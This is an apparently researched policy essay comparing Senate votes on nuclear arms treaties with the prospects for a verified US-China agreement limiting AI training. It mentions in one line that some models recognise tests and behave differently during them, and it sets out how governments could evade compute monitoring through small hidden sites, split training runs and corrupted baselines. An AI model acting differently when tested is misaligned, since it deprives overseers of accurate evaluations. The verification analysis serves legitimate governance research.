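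A senator can therefore learn something from the hawkish president's signature, because a hawk would not have signed unless he expected the adversary to comply. A dovish president would have signed either way, so the senator needs other evidence that the treaty is safe. In the model, that evidence comes from a hawkish colleague who has seen the intelligence and endorses the treaty. The colleague can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still believe him even if they know about the deal, because he would have demanded more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Kreps and her co-authors call this extra cost the ratification premium.

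They compared Nixon's SALT I with Carter's SALT II, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Obama's New START. In each pair the Republican got the Senate's consent without trouble, while the Democrat had to offer large concessions. The first pair differs less than this suggests, because Nixon's defence secretary also told senators that SALT I was safe only if Congress paid for new weapons. Two pairs are a small sample, and the treaties in each pair had different terms. Obama's spending plan, which he enlarged during the negotiations with Kyl, fits the model well. His own defence secretary, Gates, welcomed the spending, and Penketh quotes him calling the treaty "a vehicle to finally be able to get what we need" for the arsenal.

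Kreps and colleagues also tabulated support by party for the main American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties and the comprehensive test ban. Republican support was 91 percent for the INF Treaty, 88 percent for START I, 91 percent for START II and 100 percent for the Moscow Treaty, all signed by Republican presidents. It was 7 percent for the comprehensive test ban and 32 percent for New START, both signed by Democrats. Democratic support was at least 83 percent for every treaty. The gap between the parties has grown since 1963, when 76 percent of Republicans voted for Kennedy's test ban.

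The Senate's vote on START II helps to separate trust in the president who signed a treaty from plain partisanship. Bush had signed the treaty, but the Senate voted in January 1996, the year Clinton ran for re-election. The Republican majority could have denied him a success and cited the treaty's known monitoring gaps as the reason. Only four senators voted no. Hostility to Clinton evidently did not turn most Republicans against a treaty that their own president had negotiated.

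The Moscow Treaty fits the model less well. In the model, a president's signature is no evidence that the adversary will comply if the president would have cut his forces whatever the adversary did. Bush had said that he would cut deployed warheads with or without Russia, so by that standard his signature gave senators little evidence that Russia would comply. They trusted his judgment that 2,200 warheads were enough, but many of them did not trust Obama's judgment that 1,550 were.

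### Why votes cannot settle the question of motive

The model also shows why it is hard to infer a senator's motive from his vote. Some senators gain politically if a president of the other party fails, and in the model this has the same effect as being more hawkish. With the numbers above, a hawkish senator with $g = 2$ will vote for the treaty only if he thinks the chance of compliance is above 59 percent. A moderate with $g = 1$ needs only 18 percent, but if he also gains 0.045 from the president's defeat, his threshold rises to 59 percent. If both senators put the chance at 40 percent, both will vote no, and both can truthfully say that they are not confident enough that the adversary will comply.

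Comparing their votes on treaties from presidents of different parties could in principle distinguish the two, because the moderate's political gain disappears when his own party holds the White House. But the Republican presidents who signed these treaties also had more hawkish reputations than the Democrats, so trust in the president changed along with his party. Separating the effects of trust and party would require a Democratic president with a reputation as a hawk or a Republican with a reputation as a dove, and there is no clear example of either among the treaties since 1979.

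Senators also vote against proposals they agree with. During the debate on the Moscow Treaty, Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed that the president give the Senate 60 days' notice before withdrawing from the treaty. Biden thought the Senate was entitled to demand much more, but he voted against the amendment because he feared Bush would abandon the treaty over it. The amendment lost by 44 votes to 50. Biden's vote would have looked like a defence of presidential power if he had not explained his reasons on the floor, according to the Congressional Record.

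Former officials who no longer had to face voters provide a rough comparison with senators. In 1999, Kissinger, Schlesinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, all doubted that the United States could do without nuclear tests. In 2010, all three urged the Senate to approve New START, and Schlesinger thought approval "obligatory". Experienced Republican hawks could therefore distinguish between the test ban treaty and New START on their merits, while most Republican senators opposed both.

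McCain faced a conservative challenger in an August 2010 primary, which may have influenced him. But Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from that December in which 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, so pressure from the general public can't have been great. Robert Joseph, a former undersecretary of state for arms control, disagreed with Kissinger and told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty's ambiguities would undermine confidence.

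### Four kinds of senator

The senators in the first group were sincere and would change their votes. This group includes Boren, Cohen, the critics of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and probably Glenn, though he never got to vote on SALT II. These senators asked for something that negotiators could deliver, and they stopped objecting when they got it.

Lugar also belongs in this group, although he did not ask for high confidence in monitoring. He accepted serious gaps in treaties on weapons the United States had already decided it could spare, but rejected the test ban, which he thought would make the country give up something it needed. His standard for verification depended on how much harm undetected cheating could do.

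Helms, Humphrey, Symms and Wallop opposed arms control treaties more consistently than most senators. They very likely believed what they said about Soviet cheating, but no monitoring improvement that negotiators could realistically have won would have changed their votes. This group was small, since only four to six senators voted against each of the INF Treaty, START I and START II.

Most of the 51 votes against the test ban and the 26 against New START must therefore have come from a third and much larger group, senators who accepted known gaps in some treaties and cited them against others. Kyl, McCain and Bond are the best-documented examples. The president's party and the effect on American weapons predict their votes better than the quality of the inspections does. Some of them may have reasoned like the senators in the model and wanted more proof from a president whose judgment they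 doubted. Their objection would then have been sincere, but better inspections alone would not have met it. Kyl made many complaints after New START passed, and only one concerned monitoring, which also suggests that better inspections would not have been enough.

The fourth group, which included Biden, Kerry and most other Democrats after 1988, complained about verification when they thought a treaty was weak but voted for it anyway.

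Chambliss's sincerity is harder to judge. He voted for the Moscow Treaty and against Kerry's amendment in his first months in the Senate. In 2010 he said verification was probably his main concern, and he voted no after reading the classified estimate. He may have found something in it that alarmed him, or he may have been looking for a reason to oppose Obama. Nobody without access to the estimate can say whether it justified his vote.

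## How much of an AI agreement could be verified

Senators who cared about monitoring, as David Boren did, would want to know which parts of an AI agreement the United States could check. The answer depends on the rule. Developers build an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. An agreement could restrict this process or its results in several ways, and three possible rules would each need different monitoring:

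- A cap on training compute would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in any one run. Monitors would have to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether any large group of them is missing from the lists.
- Required testing before release would oblige developers to check new models for dangerous abilities. Monitors would need evidence that the model a company tested is the one it later offers, and that nobody is using untested models in secret.
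- A pause on the most advanced systems would need everything the cap needs. It would also need assurance that nobody is improving AI in ways that use few chips, such as inventing better training methods.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitors those above $10^{22}$. The draft would be severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. It also bans some AI research and prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025), or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the two governments delay superintelligence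 (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

### Finding undeclared chips

Undeclared chips raise the same problem as undeclared SS-20s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after more tracing. But knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and a public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips. Some chips are in places where American law forbids them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

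Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records also help, because data centres draw nearly constant power, but the host government controls them.

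Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the essential manufacturing machines. An agreement could track each chip from the factory to a monitored building. To track chips made in China, Americans would need access to Chinese factories. Bills in Congress would require exported chips to report their location, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A chip can do this by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but a thief who extracts its secret key could fake its location.

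### How many hidden chips would matter

The importance of a hidden site depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposed caps ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. If each H100 performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, $N$ chips need

$$t = \frac{C}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times N}$$

seconds to reach a cap of $C$ FLOP. The table shows the results.

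| Cap | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 5,000 years | 80 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would be fairly easy to verify, because a site small enough to escape detection by satellite would need about eight years to exceed it. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be very hard to verify, because a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. The 16 chips that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could pass its lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a strict cap they could hardly verify and a loose one that would permit many powerful models. Better training methods would make the choice harder each year, because developers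 could build equally capable models with less compute and governments would have to lower the cap to restrict the same capabilities.

A cheater could also divide the work among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out one large run, so a search for one huge building could miss them.

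### Checking declared data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Counting would show that no chips had left, but not what the remaining chips were computing. An operator might say its chips were only doing inference (running finished models to answer users) while it secretly trained a new model.

One answer is for inspectors to require a full account of the operator's chip time and re-run a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Small gaps in that account would matter. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, the other 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, half the strictest cap.

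Sensors could make more of an AI agreement verifiable. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current feeding a chip for 23.4 hours. A statistical model fitted to recordings of the chip idling or doing inference flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

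That is impressive for one sensor, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. Also, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

Other devices would record the data passing between chips or build checks into the chips themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that a determined government could get round such devices until engineers have done much more work on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly describes metering on chips and cryptographic proof of training as still at the research stage, though it lists power monitoring,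 trade records and physical inspection as ready for use.

A pause could avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can tell whether a data centre is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Any activity would be a violation, which is the same advantage that the ban on SS-20s had over a cap. But a shutdown would also stop the AI services that millions of people use. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a milder pause that would let data centres run existing models while inspectors checked that they trained no new ones. Inspectors would then again have to distinguish running models from training them.

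### Checking tests before release

Verifying required tests is easier in one respect, because foreign governments would notice when a company released a product to the public and could test it themselves.

The company could still substitute a different model after the tests. In November 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, published FlashProve, a prototype that can prove mathematically that a particular model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving a reply took at least 72 times as much chip time as writing it. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7 percent to a company's computing. If the company used another model for 1 percent of replies, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least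 one substituted reply.

FlashProve would not show whether the tests were good. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that a model's scores can show only that investigators should look further. A rule about release also leaves out models that a company or an army keeps for its own use, which may be the ones another government fears most.

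### Research, copies and people who talk

Scher cites a study of the improvements in training methods behind two leading models. Researchers had developed about half of those improvements with fewer than eight H100s, an amount of compute he calls "effectively undetectable". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard verification is. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips.

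Copied model weights are even harder to control. A government could promise to delete a model, or never to steal one, but a copy fits on storage devices that nobody can search for. Scher doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state. A stolen model would let a secret project start from the best system available, although the project would still need chips to run it.

People may be the best source of information about secret projects. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are the methods governments could use soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work. Scher suggests modelling a programme on the American one that pays people who report securities fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and adding asylum for informants' families. A project with thousands of employees would probably have someone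 willing to talk, but a loyal team of 20 might not. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project could run thousands of copies of them and employ very few people who might inform on it.

### Grades for each provision

The table grades the three rules much as the Senate Intelligence Committee graded SALT II in 1979. The grades assume today's tools, inspectors at declared sites, and a government that tries to hide its violations. None of the sources uses this scale. Where the table names a source, the grade follows closely from that source's findings. Grades marked "inferred" are looser judgments.

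| Rule | Provision | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Declared sites hold the chips they list | High | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cap | No hidden site with more than 100,000 chips | High to moderate | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Cap | No hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Moderate | Inferred |
| Cap | No hidden site with fewer than 10,000 chips | Low | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Cap | Declared chips train nothing above the cap | Moderate to low | Baker and colleagues |
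| Testing | Companies test the models they release | High to moderate | Inferred |
| Testing | The released model is the one they tested | Moderate | Inferred |
| Testing | Nobody uses untested models in secret | Low | Inferred |
| Pause | Declared data centres are switched off | High | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Pause | Running data centres only use existing models | Moderate to low | Inferred |
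| Pause | Nobody develops better training methods | Low | Scher |
| Pause | Nobody keeps or steals forbidden weights | Low | Inferred |

Several grades could rise if verification tools improve. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, argues that research done now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify. Grades for small sites and copied weights probably would not rise much, because the difficulty there is finding the violation.

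### A year of unnoticed cheating

The timing condition, $T_d + T_r < T_a$, is much harder to meet for AI than for missiles. The Mershon Center estimated that a new Soviet missile took at least ten years to reach deployment. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a year of secret Chinese development during a pause that the United States observed would give China an eightfold gain in task length ($2^{12/4}$). If American officials then took six months to agree that China was cheating, and training a new model took another four, the gain would be about 45-fold ($2^{22/4}$).

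These figures overstate what a hidden project could do, because part of developers' recent progress came from adding huge numbers of chips. If half of the doublings came from extra chips and a secret site could not add any, capability there would double every eight months. It would grow 2.8-fold in one year and 6.7-fold in 22 months. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress further, though researchers disagree about how much.

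Withholding chips from China therefore gains time. In November 2026 the United States required foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and required licences for chip sales to five countries it considered likely routes to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But the United States has also allowed some advanced chips into China since December 2025, and smugglers have brought in many more. China would probably demand more chips in return for an agreement. Withholding them after a violation would punish China only slowly, because it could keep using those it already had.

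The United States could respond faster by keeping its idle data centres and research teams ready to restart, as Kennedy promised to stay ready to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. China would presumably do the same. Each side could then break out of a pause within weeks, much as Russia could have loaded stored warheads under New START.

### Inspectors and secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections that reveal enough to reassure one country may also help it attack or overtake the country it is inspecting. If $R$ is the least access that would reassure the inspecting country and $S$ is the most the inspected country can safely allow, they can agree only if $R \leq S$.

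AI makes both sides of this inequality worse. The same chips do permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors need close access to tell the difference, which raises $R$. $S$ is low because model weights are files that a spy could steal whole, whereas an American inspector could not take an SS-20 missile. A complete list of data centres would also help anyone planning sabotage. The United States has more to lose from theft if its models are better, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could leak sensitive information.

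Engineers are trying to lower $R$. Kimpson's sensor measures only electric current, and FlashProve's proofs do not reveal the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips so that each group can answer users but the groups cannot exchange the data needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code. Re-running a company's work is harder, because both governments would have to trust the building and the machines that received the company's data.

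Some Chinese experts are also working on these questions. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss ways to check safety commitments but say that the methods are at different stages of development and need more testing.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements. INF inspectors could tell an SS-25 from a banned SS-20 by the neutrons it gave off, but nobody has an instrument that shows in advance whether an AI model will do harm. This is a strong objection to relying on tests, but a weaker one to a compute cap, which limits something measurable, as SALT II's launcher ceilings did. Better training methods could still make the permitted compute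 more dangerous, as better guidance could for the missiles SALT II permitted.

Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies build AI and that it changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Private ownership should be manageable, because chemical companies already accept international inspectors. The speed of change is a bigger obstacle, since a cap might be out of date before the Senate voted on it.

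The most serious objection is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors who saw an SS-20 missile destroyed knew it was gone, but inspectors could watch a model being deleted without knowing whether other copies existed.

Chips are, however, easier to control than missiles were in one respect. The Soviet Union built its missiles in its own factories, while the most advanced chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. If China learns to make comparable chips in large numbers, this advantage will shrink.

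The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for an AI agreement than the missile treaties are, because it too covers materials with ordinary uses and leaves small secret projects hard to find. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, while AI is an industry it wants to lead.

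## Whether Senate hawks would accept a partly verified AI agreement

By early December 2026 the United States and China had announced a dialogue, a warning channel and one military understanding on AI. None limits how either country develops AI, and none is before the Senate. Any prediction of how hawks would vote therefore has to rely on what senators have said about China and AI, and on how their predecessors treated the arms control treaties.

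### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. It did not say what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, told a New York audience on 10 November that they would cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). The channel was still not working that month, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report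 summarised by VOA (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems either (Volný, a Czech site, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

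In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more operations but is vaguer. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard, because satellites can show an attack but not who approved it.

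Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). That week he had also told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders are due to discuss AI regulation in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German stock-market report that relies on the *South China Morning Post*.

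Even modest agreements have been slow to negotiate. The American and Chinese militaries are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What senators have said

The strongest support for an agreement comes from Democrats. On 23 September Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement on how the United States and China develop, test and use advanced AI, with "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, and cited the verified nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a model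 (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026)). The number of signatories is less than a third of the number of Democrats who will sit in the next Senate.

On the same day, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" by loosening controls on chip exports. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills that Schumer and other Democrats were pushing. The first, written by the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism, and exporters to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the second with Schumer, the Idaho Republican Jim Risch and the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. It would press allied countries to stop selling chip-making equipment to adversaries.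 Republicans had agreed to put both into the annual defence bill, but that bill was stuck until after the November elections.

Distrust of Beijing crosses party lines. In May, when Washington announced plans for AI talks with China, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them, saying the two countries needed "some kind of international agreement". Kim, a former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most doubtful of the three senators Semafor quoted, saying he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the September summit for bringing stability but said it was "very important that we continue to lead" in AI, according to IANS. In the same report, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said China had broken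 nearly every trade promise it had made.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, distrusts both China and the AI companies. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off American AI trade and research with China. That September he and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been negotiating a domestic AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. If senators cannot agree on domestic rules for American companies, they are unlikely to agree quickly on international ones.

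None of these senators has said how he would vote on a compute cap or a pause that American monitors could only partly check.

### Treaty, act of Congress or executive agreement

Trump could make an AI agreement without sending it to the Senate as a treaty. Congress could approve it by an ordinary law or joint resolution, as it did with the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972. That takes a majority in both houses, and in practice 60 senators, the number needed to end debate if opponents prolong it. A president can also conclude an executive agreement on his own authority, or make a political commitment, a promise with no legal force.

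Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, a president may not commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with approval from Congress. The law plainly covers missiles, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that a private company trains for customers. Hawks who call AI the decisive military technology would have a good argument that it does.

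The main precedent for avoiding a treaty vote is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment. In March 2015 Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress then passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave it up to 60 days to examine the deal and required the State Department to assess whether the United States could verify Iranian compliance. The Senate passed the act 98 to 1, with Cotton voting against it because he thought it too weak.

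A treaty fails if 34 senators oppose it, but under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, 34 senators were enough to save the nuclear deal. Congress could stop the deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval. Obama would have vetoed the resolution, and 34 senators could have sustained his veto. The resolution never reached him because in September 2015 its supporters won only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. Those votes against the deal came from all 54 Republicans and four Democrats, including Schumer. Blumenthal and Wyden backed the deal despite their distrust of Iran, so distrust of the other government does not always decide a senator's vote.

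The Iran deal is an imperfect model for AI because it restricted little of the United States' own activity. Obama had to suspend sanctions, which existing law let him do. A compute cap would require American companies to stop training certain models, and a president probably could not order this without a new law. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report very large training runs, a much smaller demand than forbidding them. The American programme for testing advanced models before release is voluntary, as Van Hollen's letter noted. So Congress would probably have to legislate before the United States could comply with a cap or a pause, whatever form the agreement took.

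Under an agreement more like the Iran deal, Trump would allow more chip exports in return for Chinese limits on AI. He could do most of that without Congress. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had this kind of bargain in mind in September when she said Congress should set export policy by law instead of leaving it to negotiations with China.

An agreement that avoids the Senate is also easy to abandon. Trump left the Iran deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Chinese negotiators will remember this when they decide how much to concede for a presidential promise. Some hawks might see the ease of exit as an advantage, since it was part of why they praised the Moscow Treaty.

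### Counting votes in the new Senate

Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 when the new Senate meets in January 2027 (CBS News, 2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The table shows how many Republican votes an agreement would need if all 100 senators voted.

| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed for a treaty (67 votes) | Share of Republicans | Republicans needed to end debate on a bill (60 votes) |
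|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 25 percent | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 36 percent | 9 |
| 10 | 21 | 48 percent | 14 |
| 20 | 31 | 70 percent | 24 |

If each party backed an AI treaty as strongly as it backed the nuclear treaties that Republican presidents signed, the figures from Kreps and colleagues imply roughly 85 votes or more. If Republicans backed it only as strongly as they backed the test ban or New START, 3 to 14 of their 44 senators would vote yes. Even with every Democrat in favour, the treaty would then get 59 to 70 votes, so a Democratic president could easily fall short of the required two-thirds.

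Only Trump, or another Republican if he left office early, can send an agreement to the current Senate, because its membership will change again before the next president takes office in January 2029. The larger concessions that dovish presidents must make to win the Senate's consent are therefore not needed yet. Negotiators who want a treaty would do better to finish it under a Republican president, provided he is willing to sign one.

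The elections also removed some Republicans who might have crossed party lines for a Democrat. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, lost her seat (Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026)). Almost all of the others had left the Senate years earlier.

### Why hawks might accept it

Republican hawks would be under strong partisan pressure to support an agreement that Trump had signed. His signature would also be some evidence that China would comply, since a president who attacks "globalist regulation" would presumably not limit American AI unless he expected it to. In the model that Kreps and colleagues use, a hawk's signature reassures senators for this reason. Trump's signature would be less reassuring, because he has relaxed some chip controls and values his personal relationship with Xi. A sceptical senator could suspect that he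 had traded AI limits for soybean purchases or a quieter trade dispute.

Hawks have also accepted poor monitoring before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Moscow Treaty, but both treaties covered weapons the United States had already decided it could do without.

Presidents have won hawks' votes by agreeing to new weapons, and for an AI agreement they could offer measures that also improve monitoring. Cotton's bill, which hawks already want, would help track chips roughly as New START's serial numbers helped track missiles. More money for intelligence on Chinese data centres, like the intelligence funding David Boren obtained in 1988, would be cheap and hard to oppose. Trump may lose his chance to offer the chip bill, though, since Congress could pass it without any agreement. Beijing also objects to such controls. The warhead plants Kyl wanted did not directly burden Moscow, but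 tighter chip controls would burden China, which would probably ask for something in return.

Fear of AI itself has no close parallel in the nuclear debates. Hawks in 1988 did not think American missiles endangered Americans, so the INF Treaty's value to them depended on what the Soviets did. A senator who thinks any country's AI could escape human control would see some benefit in American restraint even if China cheated.

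A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $C$ be what the United States gains if China keeps to the limits, $L$ what it loses if China cheats and pulls ahead, $K$ the value of the American progress it gives up, and $S$ the safety it gains by slowing its own AI. A senator who puts the chance of successful cheating at $q$ votes yes if $S - K + (1-q)C > qL$, or

$$q < \frac{C + S - K}{C + L}.$$

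With invented values of $C=2$, $L=6$ and $K=1$, this gives the following thresholds:

| Senator's view | Highest acceptable chance of successful cheating |
|---|---|
| Sees no danger in American AI ($S=0$) | 12.5 percent |
| Sees some danger in it ($S=2$) | 37.5 percent |
| Sees no danger, but chip controls halve the loss from cheating ($L=3$) | 20 percent |
| Sees some danger, and chip controls halve the loss | 60 percent |

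A senator who sees no danger in American AI would need very good monitoring to support an agreement, and current tools cannot provide it. A senator who sees some danger and trusts the chip controls could support one even if a cheater had a better than even chance of escaping detection.

Some evidence suggests that this fear is spreading. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill treats American models as dangerous. Trump said after Shenzhen that the technology "may be too super". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. KJZZ reports growing technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director. It also reports opposition to unlimited data-centre growth among voters of both parties. But most hawkish senators have so far treated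 the danger from AI as a reason for domestic rules or for keeping chips out of China. The clearest call for a pause after Wang's essay came from Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, which has no vote on treaties.

### Why hawks might refuse it

AI may change too quickly for the Senate's procedures. The Senate approved the INF Treaty nearly six months after it was signed and New START more than eight months after. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention almost three and a half years after Clinton submitted it. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 2.6-fold during a delay as long as the INF Treaty's, 4.4-fold during one as long as New START's, and more than a thousandfold during one as long as the chemical convention's, though the trend might not last that long. Negotiators could let a joint commission lower the cap as training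 methods improve. Hawks would be reluctant to give Chinese officials half the seats on such a body, and a senator could reasonably object to consenting to limits he had not seen.

The United States also has a lead to protect. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters of the test ban argued in 1999 that it would preserve the American nuclear lead, and an AI pause might preserve the AI lead for a while by stopping both countries where they stood. A cap on training runs would not preserve it, because the country that is behind could keep working until it reached the cap, while the leader waited there. The equal limits that Henry Jackson used to demand would hurt the United States here, because it would have to leave more chips unused.

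Distrust of China is stronger and better founded than it was a few years ago. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking a 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying, which includes an investigation into possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The US government also now says that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. In 1979 senators could examine a record of compliance disputes that American officials had raised with Moscow over several years in a joint commission, but senators today have no comparable record for China.

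Distrust alone did not defeat the INF Treaty, but the Soviets had accepted inspectors by then, and China has accepted nothing similar for AI.

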